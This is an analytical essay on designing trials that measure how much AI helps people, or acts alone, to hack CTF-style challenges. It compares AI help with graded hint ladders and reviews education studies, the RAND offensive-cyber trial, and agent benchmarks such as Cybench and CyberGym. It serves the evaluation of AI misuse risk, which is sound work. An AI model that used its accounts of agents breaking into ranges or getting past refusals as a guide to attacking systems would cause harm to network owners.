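KYPO assigns help by formula, but education researchers have assigned it at random, mostly in mathematics. Several have compared prepared hints with help from an AI. These experiments come closest to a hacking trial with a hint arm, but they usually aim to teach students to solve problems later without help, whereas a hacking trial usually measures whether people can solve the task they are given with whatever help they have.

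### The assistance dilemma

The education researchers Ken Koedinger and Vincent Aleven used the term "assistance dilemma" for the problem of deciding how much help to give a learner. Learners stay stuck if a hint reveals too little, but don't have to think for themselves if it reveals too much. The dilemma arises because the goal is learning; if the only goal were to finish the exercise, the most explicit hint would always be best.

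*Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the hints that tutoring software gives. The most explicit is the bottom-out hint, which gives a student who is entirely stuck the exact answer or final step. A walkthrough that includes the flag does the same.

When hints are available on request, students can click through the early ones to reach the answer. Researchers use the term "hint abuse" for requesting hints rapidly without engaging with the material. JetBrains' *How Students Are Using AI-Powered Hints in Programming Courses* mentions a study of a database course where students often requested a second hint within ten seconds of the first. Because some students click through to the end and others stop early, an experiment that compares students with and without on-demand hints measures the combined effect of different hint levels.

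Next-step hints, which suggest the learner's next action, can help learners finish more work. Tithi and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which students who had these hints in a logic tutor attempted and completed more proofs than students without them, and were less likely to drop out. But finishing more work or finishing sooner does not always mean learning more. *Student Log-Data from a Randomized Evaluation of Educational Technology* (2018) describes an experiment, published in 1995, that randomly assigned students to different versions of a computer tutor. Students who could request hints finished the lesson faster than those who could not, but the researchers detected no effect on learning.

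Tithi and colleagues also report that hints pointing several steps ahead made students with more prior knowledge more efficient, but slightly increased the mental effort of weaker students. Researchers who test a set of graded hints only on experienced players may therefore misjudge how much the vaguer hints help beginners.

### Hints written by people and by AI

Pardos and Bhandari (2023), in *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints*, ran a pilot with 77 people recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk. Each participant took a three-question test, practised on five problems with either human-written or ChatGPT hints, and took the same test again. In elementary algebra, scores rose by 25 percentage points with human-written hints and 11 with ChatGPT's. In intermediate algebra, they rose by 24 and 2 points, respectively.

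The intermediate algebra groups were not comparable, so these results are weaker evidence in favor of the human tutors than they appear. The ChatGPT group had averaged 80% on the first test and had little room to improve, while the human-tutor group had averaged 51%. ChatGPT also gave one worked solution per problem, while the human tutors had written sequences of hints and smaller questions, so the pilot could not separate the effect of who wrote the help from the effect of its form.

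The same researchers then ran a larger experiment that covered four subjects and included a group without hints. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics skills*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) analysed data from 274 of the 394 people they recruited. Most of the others had skipped one of the tests entirely.

| | No hints | Human-written hints | ChatGPT solutions |
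|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 90 | 86 | 98 |
| Average score before practice | 55% | 53% | 44% |
| Average score after practice | 57% | 65% | 61% |
| Gain in percentage points | 2 | 12 | 17 |
| Average time spent | 5 min 40 s | 7 min 58 s | 8 min 13 s |

The ChatGPT group gained significantly more than the group without hints (p = 0.011). The group with human-written hints also gained more than the group without hints, but not significantly (p = 0.087). The two hint groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.416), but the experiment could not rule out a real difference, so this is weaker evidence than the word "equivalent" in the title suggests.

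Which hint group did better depends on the measure. The ChatGPT group gained more but had a lower final score than the group with human-written hints, partly because more of the ChatGPT group happened to get College Algebra, where scores were very low. If all four subjects count equally, the average final score is 62% in both hint groups and 54% in the group without hints. A trial that converts an AI effect into a hint level could face the same problem, so the researchers should choose the measure before they see the results.

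This experiment had the three arms that a hacking trial would need, but it differed from such a trial in important ways. Everyone, including the group without hints, could open a bottom-out hint and paste in the answer, so anyone could get through the practice problems. Only the final test could show whether the hints had helped. That test measured learning, but it was given immediately after practice and repeated the questions asked at the start.

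The participants with AI help read solutions that ChatGPT had written in advance, and could not ask it about them. The researchers had checked these solutions and removed every problem for which ChatGPT gave a wrong answer or wrong working. In a separate check by six raters, an average of 32% of ChatGPT's solutions failed. Someone using that December 2022 version of ChatGPT directly would have encountered these errors. The experiment measured the effect of correct AI-written solutions, which is closer to testing another set of prepared hints than to testing live access to an AI.

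Later experiments on ASSISTments, an online learning platform, produced similar results. Tithi and colleagues report that Haim and colleagues (2024) compared explanations by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with explanations by teachers and with no support. Students did better with the AI's explanations than with no support, and as well as with the teachers'. Worden and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 check the explanations first, which removed faulty ones without reducing learning.

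*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which students could talk to the AI. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Eedi runs a mathematics platform, and LearnLM is Google's AI model for teaching. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to pre-written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. For each tutoring session, the platform then chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. The students' screens looked the same in both cases.

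Students received help after getting the first question of a unit wrong. The pre-written hint addressed the specific mistake behind the student's answer, so it was much more specific than a hint like "Use nmap". LearnLM was instructed to guide students to correct their own mistakes without revealing the answer.

| Outcome after the help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
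|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on at least one remaining attempt in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On the second attempt, students with LearnLM did 27.6 percentage points better than students with a pre-written hint. On the next unit, which covered a new topic, the difference was 10 points. For human tutors, it fell from 25.8 points to 4.5. The same help therefore looks much more effective when researchers measure whether students can fix the current mistake than when they measure success on the next problem.

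Students tutored by LearnLM scored an estimated 5.5 points higher on the next unit than those with human tutors, but this advantage is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. A human tutor also reviewed every LearnLM message and could edit or replace it, so the trial did not test the AI alone. The tutors sent 74.4% of the messages unchanged. They most often changed one because LearnLM's questioning was about to exasperate the student, so students might have done worse without supervision.

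The study also had no group without help. The researchers give 33.3% as the success rate for students who rule out their first answer and guess, but real students who tried again might have done much better, so it is unclear how much the pre-written hints helped. A hacking trial with one hint arm and no unassisted control would have the same gap. It could show that the AI helped more than the hint, but not how much either improved on working unaided.

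### Practice with AI followed by a test without it

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested what happens when students lose access to the AI they practised with. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' university, describes GPT Tutor as having teacher input and giving hints rather than answers.

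According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. These are relative increases, so the group without AI solved at most 44% of the problems, since a 127% increase from 44% reaches about 100%.

The students then took a test without AI. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the group without AI. Bastani and colleagues attribute the lower scores to students using GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

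GPT Tutor more than doubled the number of problems students solved during practice but did not measurably improve their later test performance. GPT Base also raised the number solved during practice but lowered test performance, so no one could have predicted the test results from the practice results alone.

GPT Tutor, which was restricted to hints, raised practice scores more than GPT Base, which could give answers. The teachers' input may have made GPT Tutor more accurate, or students may have misused GPT Base's answers. Either way, an AI that will give full solutions doesn't necessarily help as much as a walkthrough, and a wrong solution can be less useful than a correct hint.

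These findings are compatible with the experiments in which AI help improved learning. LearnLM had instructions to withhold answers, and Pardos and Bhandari's participants read correct worked solutions and took the test minutes later. Bastani's GPT Base group could have the chatbot solve the problem for them. Learning seems to depend heavily on whether students still have to do some of the work.

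### AI tutors in cybersecurity courses

Evidence from cybersecurity teaching is much weaker. *EDUHints* (Wolff, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts hints for hands-on security exercises, using a small language model to keep costs down. An instructor reviews each hint before the student sees it. The researchers tried the system in class and collected written opinions from 15 students in three short surveys. These opinions can show whether students like the hints, but not whether the hints help them solve more exercises or learn more.

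Large effects can also fail to show up in student ratings. In the LearnLM trial, students rated tutoring 3.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and pre-written hints 3.6. The survey had only 27 responses, too few to reliably distinguish the two, although success rates on the second attempt differed by more than 25 percentage points.

A much larger study took place on pwn.college, an online platform for learning hacking. Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, followed 309 students who used an AI tutor called SENSAI during a 15-week course in spring 2025. The students sent it 142,526 messages about 383 CTF-style challenges. SENSAI ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could see the student's latest saved file and recent terminal activity. It had instructions to teach by asking questions and did not have the solutions.

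The study measured whether students completed challenges, which the researchers note doesn't necessarily reflect learning. It had no group without the tutor. The participants' median completion rates were within 4.8 percentage points of those for the whole course in every module, but this does not show that SENSAI made no difference, because the course figures include the participants themselves and may include other students who used it.

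The researchers instead compared ways of using the tutor. They divided conversations of four or more messages into two types. In "proactive" conversations, students tended to ask specific questions about work they had already started. In "reactive" ones, they tended to begin confused, or to paste in code and errors and wait for an explanation. Proactive conversations had equal or higher completion rates in all nine modules. The gap was under 1% in introductory material and 14.3% in the most advanced.

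Students who understand a challenge can ask more specific questions about it and are also more likely to solve it, so this comparison doesn't show that teaching students to ask better questions would close the gap. Comparing people who open hints with people who don't has the same weakness.

The messages are more useful for judging how well a hint ladder can replace an AI. About 35% asked SENSAI to find a fault or confirm that an approach was right, which a prepared hint can rarely do, and another 22% supplied information, such as terminal output. Only 13% came from students who did not know how to proceed, when a prepared hint is most likely to help. Another 15% asked how to carry out a particular step, which a level 2 hint can sometimes explain.

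Only 3.5% of students' messages to SENSAI asked for the full solution. Participants in a hacking trial may ask for it much more often, because SENSAI usually refused and students had reason to stop asking. The students were also taking a graded course that prohibited other AI tools, although the researchers could not check whether they complied.

Students reported that SENSAI became less useful as the material got harder. If the same is true of the AI in a hacking trial, it might help as much as level 2 on an easy task and less than level 1 on a hard one.

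### Completing a task now and doing one alone later

Misuse trials mainly need to measure task completion with help, because an attacker can keep using the chatbot during an attack, while a student has to put it away before an exam. The lower test scores in Bastani and colleagues' experiment therefore offer little reassurance about misuse, since someone who learns less from a chatbot can still do more damage while using it.

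Later unaided skill matters if the attacker might lose access to the AI assistant, for example because the provider closes the account. It can also affect completion within a trial that has several related tasks, since what participants learn from one may help them with the next. A walkthrough could get everyone through the first task but teach them little, while a hint that makes them work out the command could help them complete the third. An average over all the tasks would then mix the immediate effect of the help with the effect of what people learned from it.

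Even when each level of a hint ladder helps participants complete a task more than the level before it, the later levels may teach them less. The table extends the invented trial described at the start by adding invented results for a similar task that participants attempt a week later without help.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task with the assigned help | 40% | 47% | 59% | 93% | 58% |
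| Solve a similar task alone a week later | 30% | 36% | 42% | 33% | 33% |

On the original task, the AI group did about as well as the level 2 group. On the later task, the AI group scored 33%, which is halfway between levels 0 and 1 but also equal to level 3, so the score does not identify a single level. If the AI had reduced later performance by 17%, as GPT Base did, the AI group would have scored 25%, which matches no level on the ladder.

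## Randomised hacking trials and what they compared AI with

Education researchers have compared AI help with prepared hints, but the main randomised trial of AI in hacking only compared people who had AI with people who didn't. Most of the gains could have been due to chance, and nearly everyone failed the harder tasks. With only those two groups, it is hard to tell whether the AI gave little help or the tasks were too hard for any help to matter.

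### The RAND trial

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned the trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers gave half of them access to AI and put the other half in control groups without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours to work on the harder challenges, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) explain in a follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

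The trial had three attack chains, in which each step depends on the one before. For example, an attacker might find a vulnerable service, use it to get into a machine and then take full control of the machine. The tasks covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND was interested in attackers below expert level, so the researchers reported results separately for novices and for people with more technical skill.

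| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points more | 5 percentage points more |
| Speed among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completing the harder chains | Nearly everyone failed | Nearly everyone failed |

The completion results were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the speed ratios, but the AI could still have had an effect. If the trial had 40 novices in each group, and 40% finished without AI and 58% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 40 percentage points. That range includes both zero and the 19-point gain from level 2 hints in the invented trial described earlier. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in both estimates.

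Another weakness of the speed ratios is that they cover only people who completed a challenge. If the AI enabled some slower participants to finish, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the ratios would understate how much the AI sped up people who would have finished anyway.

Safeguards also affected the results. Models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants (a fifth of the AI group, or about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much the models help when they sometimes refuse, which is the right measure for a would-be attacker with an ordinary account. An attacker with an unrestricted model might get more help.

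It is less clear how much help the control groups had. RAND's published summary specifies only that they had no AI, so they may have been able to search the web or ask staff for help. Participants seem to have worked through a series of questions, since Aguirre and colleagues report results for the first questions in the chains. If these questions resembled those in Hack The Box's Guided Mode, participants with and without AI would have known from them what to look for next, and the AI would have had less to add.

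### What hint arms could have shown

The results on the harder chains show a floor effect, so the AI may have given no help, or a good deal of help that still fell short. Two comparison groups given hints could have narrowed this down. The completion rates in the table are invented.

| Control | AI | Level 2 hints | Walkthrough | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 2% | 5% | The chain was too hard or too long for these participants, even with full instructions. |
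| 2% | 3% | 4% | 70% | Participants could finish with enough help, but neither the AI nor the level 2 hints gave enough. |
| 2% | 3% | 45% | 75% | The AI gave less help than the level 2 hints. |

The first result would provide very little evidence about the AI, and the researchers would need an easier chain or more time. This result is a realistic possibility, because players on KYPO completed only 61% of the levels where they displayed the solution, and a long chain gives people more chances to fail. If participants with a walkthrough had an 80% chance of carrying out each of five steps, only 33% would finish.

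The second result would show that the AI fell well short of a walkthrough, but researchers could not measure its help more precisely because the control, AI and level 2 groups would all score at or near the minimum. To separate the groups, they would need to compare how far people got along the chain.

On the easiest chain, a hint arm could have served as a positive control. If level 2 hints had raised novices' completion rate by 45 points, this would have been evidence that the trial could detect that much help, and the AI's 18 points would look modest by comparison. If the hints had produced an uncertain gain of 15 points, the researchers would have had good reason not to treat the uncertain AI result as reassuring.

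Hint arms could also identify the steps that stop people. If a hint for one step lets many more people finish the whole chain, that step is a bottleneck. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future measurements focus on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

### Whether the early gain resembled a first hint

The AI helped novices most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. They think the AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every task.

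This sounds like the effect of a level 1 hint such as "Use nmap", which gets a person started and then offers no further help. But a chatbot remains available after the first question, and it may keep helping in ways that are hard to see in the results. Suppose that 40 of 100 novices without AI answer the first question, and 20 of them go on to answer the second. With AI, 60 of 100 answer the first question and 27 the second. Among people who reached the second question, the success rate is then 50% without AI and 45% with it. The rate could be lower with AI even if the AI helped people with the second question, because the AI group now includes about 20 people who needed help to get that far and are probably weaker than the rest.

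A third group that received a hint for the first question only would make the comparison fairer. If 60 of its 100 members answered the first question and 27 the second, the AI would have added nothing beyond that hint. If 60 answered the first but only 20 the second, the AI must have done more, either by helping with the second question or by teaching people something on the first that they could reuse. Adding this group would not separate skill from motivation, because getting the first answer right probably encourages people however they got it.

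Schachner and Wachter (2026) also conclude in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* that AI makes it easier to get started by giving a beginner an overview, structure and guidance. Their study followed one of the paper's two authors, a computer science student with no hacking experience, as she used an AI agent framework over almost a year. For comparison, they used self-reported times from a survey of 29 people who had attempted challenges from an Austrian competition. This design can suggest how AI helps beginners but can't measure the size of the effect.

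### A randomised study of reverse engineering

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. For *Decompiling the Synergy*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues asked 24 novices and 24 experts to analyse two CTF-style programs. The novices averaged two years' experience, so they were probably more skilled than those in the RAND trial. The researchers also recruited people who had already used AI for reverse engineering.

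For each participant, the researchers randomly chose which of the two programs would come with AI help. The AI could summarise a section of code, rename its variables, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions in a chat window. Participants could choose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the other program, they had the same analysis software and a web browser, but not the AI features. Everyone could watch an introductory video that demonstrated the software on a toy program. The study did not include prepared hints for the two programs.

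Participants wrote an explanation of how to obtain the flag instead of submitting it, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, which Basque and colleagues report as a 98.55% improvement (p = 0.03). Experts did not improve significantly. The paper also gives 0.06 as the novices' rate without AI, which would make the gain much smaller. That figure is probably an average over both programs, since the scores beside it match the averages for all sessions.

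A higher rate does not necessarily mean that people understood more. Someone who scores 3 in 40 minutes has a higher rate (0.075 per minute) than someone who scores 6 in 100 minutes (0.06 per minute), but half the score. For misuse, the second person is probably the greater concern, because an attacker usually needs a method that works and can spend another hour finding it.

The scoring also rewarded naming standard algorithms, such as Base64, which the AI did well. One program had three points for this and the other had two. When the AI named functions that contained standard algorithms, it was right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people. Some novices may therefore have gained points by copying a name from the AI, much as someone could copy the flag from a walkthrough that contains it.

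A hint arm could have tested this explanation. Its level 1 hint could list the standard algorithms in the program, and the researchers could compare the groups only on the remaining points. If people with the list did as well as people with AI, the AI probably helped mainly by recognising familiar code, and a short list could replace that help.

As in the RAND trial, the AI seemed to help most at the start. Nine of the ten best performers with AI asked all their questions about a function the first time they looked at it. But participants chose when to ask, and the strong ones may not have needed to ask again. The AI also misled three participants, who reported a nonexistent vulnerability that it had suggested and spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. A prepared hint can contain mistakes too, but researchers can check it before the trial.

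### Competitions without random assignment

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 people who took part in a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges. All 41 could use an AI assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and they got a two-minute video on how to use it. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it cannot measure uplift, but its chat records are useful for predicting how people in a trial would use AI.

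The most common approach, making up 38% of typical behaviour, was to paste in the whole challenge and ask the AI to solve it, although most participants had expected to work with the AI by trial and error. Participants in a trial with an ordinary chatbot would therefore probably ask for full solutions much more often than the students on pwn.college did.

Participants also tended to carry out the AI's suggestions without reviewing them. After the AI suggested a command or code, participants took a median of 23 seconds to paste back the output. They rejected fewer than 1% of these suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought that participants were serving as an interface between the AI and the computer.

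Participants' scores depended on their experience with AI. Of those who knew little about CTF topics but had a lot of experience with AI, 64% achieved intermediate or high scores. Of those with neither kind of expertise, 85% solved at most one challenge. These groups were small. The researchers also measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so people with high AI expertise had practised on similar tasks, and their scores may not reflect skill with AI alone.

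The researchers also ran the same Claude models as autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 points in about four hours of running time, enough for second place among the human teams. Its developers then gave it short hints or practical help, such as a file it could not download, on the five challenges it had failed. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it first. It might have solved one of these without help on another attempt.

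Hack The Box, a vendor, ran a much larger comparison in November 2025. Its 72-hour NeuroGrid competition included 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight and 958 human-only teams. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), about 73% of the AI teams completed at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team.

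Nobody assigned these teams at random. A team that can build an agent and connect it to the platform probably has more technical skill, and more reason to persist, than the average human-only team. This could explain why the AI teams' advantage shrank among the top teams, where most people on both sides are skilled and motivated. The advantage could also have shrunk because AI helps weaker players more, and these data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations. If the top 5% means the top 5% of each group, the comparison includes only six AI teams.

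Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that AI agents had accounts on 17 of the top 25 teams in a later competition, but it also cautions that this does not prove the agents caused the better results. The same caution applies to NeuroGrid.

None of these studies is known to have given one group prepared hints instead of AI. Other researchers may have run such a trial, since companies and governments do not have to publish their tests. Tang and colleagues propose that future competitions use an AI assistant that starts with conceptual guidance and gives more explicit help in tiers. That would control how much help the AI gives, but it would not show what the same help achieves without AI.

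### Coding agents and help beyond a walkthrough

In the follow-up study, which RAND published in June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code can run commands on a computer, whereas a chatbot's user usually has to copy them across. Using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than US$20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge and intervened only minimally, when a process stopped responding.

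The retest makes it unlikely that people failed the harder chains because the chains were impossible. It does not show that participants could have finished with a walkthrough, because a novice might need more than eight hours to carry out instructions that an agent completes in one. In at least one case, a model also used progress that a different model had already made, so that attempt did not start from the same position as a human participant's.

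The retest used newer models, an agent instead of chatbots, and RAND's own researchers instead of the participants, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no hacking expertise can now solve these challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. This is plausible because the prompts required no expertise, but no novices took part in the retest. In a trial, some novices might fail to install the agent, give up after a refusal or wait hours for a process that had stopped.

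A person who does get such an agent working may outperform a person with a walkthrough. A walkthrough gives every step, but the reader still has to type the commands, notice when the output looks wrong and fix problems the author did not foresee. A beginner can get stuck on a missing program or a mistyped address. An agent carries out the steps itself and can read an error message and try something else.

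The AI group could then do better than the group at the top of the hint ladder. If 70% of the walkthrough arm and 95% of the agent arm finished a chain, researchers could report only that the agent helped more than the level 3 walkthrough. They would also have to decide whether "help" was still the right word, since many participants might have contributed little beyond the first prompt. A walkthrough arm would still show how much of the agent's advantage came from doing the work rather than from providing the solution.

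Agents can also solve tasks that have no prepared solution. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without planting a way in. People who build ordinary training exercises plant the weaknesses themselves, so they can write down the solution. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

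The network had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but it does show a practical limit on hint ladders. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a mistake in the router's settings let them reach protected parts of the network without doing so. Someone who wrote a walkthrough from the network's design would probably have missed that route. Researchers could write a walkthrough afterwards from a successful run, but it would follow the agent's route, which might be very difficult for a person to carry out.

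## Tests that give hints to AI agents

When RAND's researchers retested their challenges with Claude Code, their prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. Other evaluators deliberately supply such knowledge to find out how close an agent is to solving a task alone. An agent that succeeds once it has a hint may have lacked little else, and it is closer than an agent that still fails. Hints also help with the floor effect, because they can reveal differences between agents that all fail unaided.

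### Splitting a task into questions

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 CTF tasks from professional-level competitions. Each agent attempted every task both with only the task description and with a series of questions, called subtasks, that led up to the flag.

One task involves a website that uses one-time passwords. The first question asks which file contains the login details, and the second asks which file contains the flaw that lets a user bypass the one-time password. The third question gives away the answer to the second by asking for the vulnerable operator in `google2fa.php`. The agent can submit one answer per question and moves on even if it is wrong.

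The results were mixed, and the models are now outdated. GPT-4o solved five tasks without the questions and seven with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven without them and six with them. Of the eight models, four did better with the questions, three did worse and one did the same. Each agent had only one attempt in each mode, so differences of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance.

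The step limits also differed. Agents had 15 steps for a whole task without the questions, but 5 steps per question with them. On a task with five questions, the guided agent had more steps in total (25) but would fail any question that needed more than five. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the hints with the effect of the limits. A human trial would have the same problem if it gave its hint arm a different amount of time.

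The questions were more useful for giving partial credit. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview each solved 10% of the tasks without guidance, but o1-preview answered an average of 46.8% of the questions correctly and Claude 3 Opus 36.8%. Even when the questions pointed to the right technique, no model could carry out the attack in the hardest task, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours.

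### Fixed levels of information

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities in real software. The agent has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired version. It can receive four different levels of information. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to attacks on websites and internal networks, with three levels for each.

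| Level | Software vulnerabilities | Websites | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's code | The site's address | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Adds a description of the vulnerability | Adds which pages are vulnerable | Adds a map of the network |
| 2 | Adds a record of where the program crashes | Adds the type of weakness on each page | Adds specific known vulnerabilities and other weaknesses |
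| 3 | Adds the repair and the repaired code | | |

These levels work like a hint ladder. For the software vulnerabilities, most of the text comes from existing records, such as the developers' notes and the fix. This makes the levels more uniform than KYPO's T2, which contained different hints in different phases. They still vary in detail, since the level 1 descriptions have a median length of 24 words and a maximum of 158.

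With GPT-4.1, an agent reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. Wang and colleagues report that levels 2 and 3 greatly increased the success rate again. But part of the gain from level 0 to level 1 may not reflect help with hacking. At level 0, the agent can look for any vulnerability but gets credit only for the one the evaluators have in mind, so it could find a different, genuine flaw and still fail. This is plausible because, across the whole evaluation, agents produced 759 inputs that also crashed the repaired versions, which is usually a sign of another flaw. A hint in a human trial could likewise raise scores by clarifying the task.

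More recently, *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) used ten of these tasks at level 1 only. It describes level 1 as the most realistic setting and says that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. This is a good reason to avoid those levels when measuring what an agent can do alone, but the leaks are what make them useful as a standard of comparison, provided that everyone knows how much each level reveals.

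Liu and colleagues tested six agents, of which GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex did best.

| GPT-5.5 | Websites | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Without hints, average of three attempts | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Without hints, solved in at least one of three attempts | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| With hints, average of three attempts | 33.0% | 46.3% |

The hints doubled the success rate on websites. But giving the agent three attempts without hints produced most of the improvement that hints did on websites, and nearly all of it on internal networks. Evaluators who compare hinted and unhinted runs therefore need to allow the same number of attempts in each. An attacker may also be able to retry, in which case a single unhinted attempt understates the threat.

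On websites, telling agents which pages were vulnerable improved most agents' results substantially, by up to 21.8 percentage points. Also telling them the type of weakness added less and did not help consistently. This fits the finding that agents often failed without ever reaching the vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. On internal networks, the map did little for several agents, while details of specific weaknesses helped more clearly.

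How much a hint helped thus depended on whether it addressed the step where the agent was stuck. Trial designers should not assume that a more explicit hint level always adds more than the one before. If beginners mostly fail to find the right page, a hint about the type of weakness could barely change their results.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe tests in which the model attacks a cyber range unaided, with hints, or with partial solver code, an unfinished program for carrying out the attack. Partial code does some of the work as well as conveying information, so it could help a person who understands the attack but can't program, whereas a written hint might not.

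### Hints for agents that stall

An evaluator can also withhold hints until an agent stops making progress. *FlashAdventure* (2025) did this outside hacking, in a test built from 34 browser adventure games. For two of the games, the researchers cut complete walkthroughs into short hints that matched each game's milestones. The agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received hints only when it had gone a set number of steps without reaching a new milestone.

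In a Sherlock Holmes game, the limit was 100 steps. Without hints, the agent reached one milestone in 1,000 steps. With hints, it completed the game in 758 steps. One hint was to go to Main Street and talk to the newspaper vendor. In an office escape game, the agent did not reach the first milestone even with hints every 50 steps. One hint was to look at the pattern of the books on a shelf and click the matching pattern on a computer. The agent had the instruction but apparently could not read the pattern well enough to follow it.

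Two games are too few to show how often this happens, but KYPO players also often failed to finish a level after displaying the solution.

*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the number of hints each player received as its outcome measure. Its 36 text-based escape games gave a hint after 50 consecutive actions without progress, so that every player could eventually finish.

| Player | Hints per game | Progress before the first hint |
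|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4.3 | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 10% |

The models date from 2024, so the gap between them and people is out of date. The method is still useful because it avoids a floor effect. Without hints, and with only finished games counted, most of the models would probably have scored close to zero, hiding the large difference between GPT-4o and the small Llama model.

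However, a hint count depends on the rule for releasing hints. A player who would find the answer on the 60th action gets a hint if the limit is 50 actions but not if it is 100. Qian and colleagues found that models that had gone 15 actions without progress rarely made any afterward, so a shorter wait would rarely have given them hints they didn't need. People may need a longer wait because they are more likely to have a sudden insight.

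### A hint that suited one model better than another

In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) compared hinted and unhinted runs of much newer models, again on a task other than hacking. They first had GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo over chat, with the goal of building as many USB desk lamps as possible on a fixed budget, and it built two. They then turned the records into a simulation, with a separate copy of Sol playing the workers, the shops and the city. In the hinted runs, the agent also received a one-page note, written as if by a previous manager, on where to buy parts and who could wire them.

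| Average lamps delivered | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 (95% interval 0.0 to 2.6) | 9.2 (7.4 to 11.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

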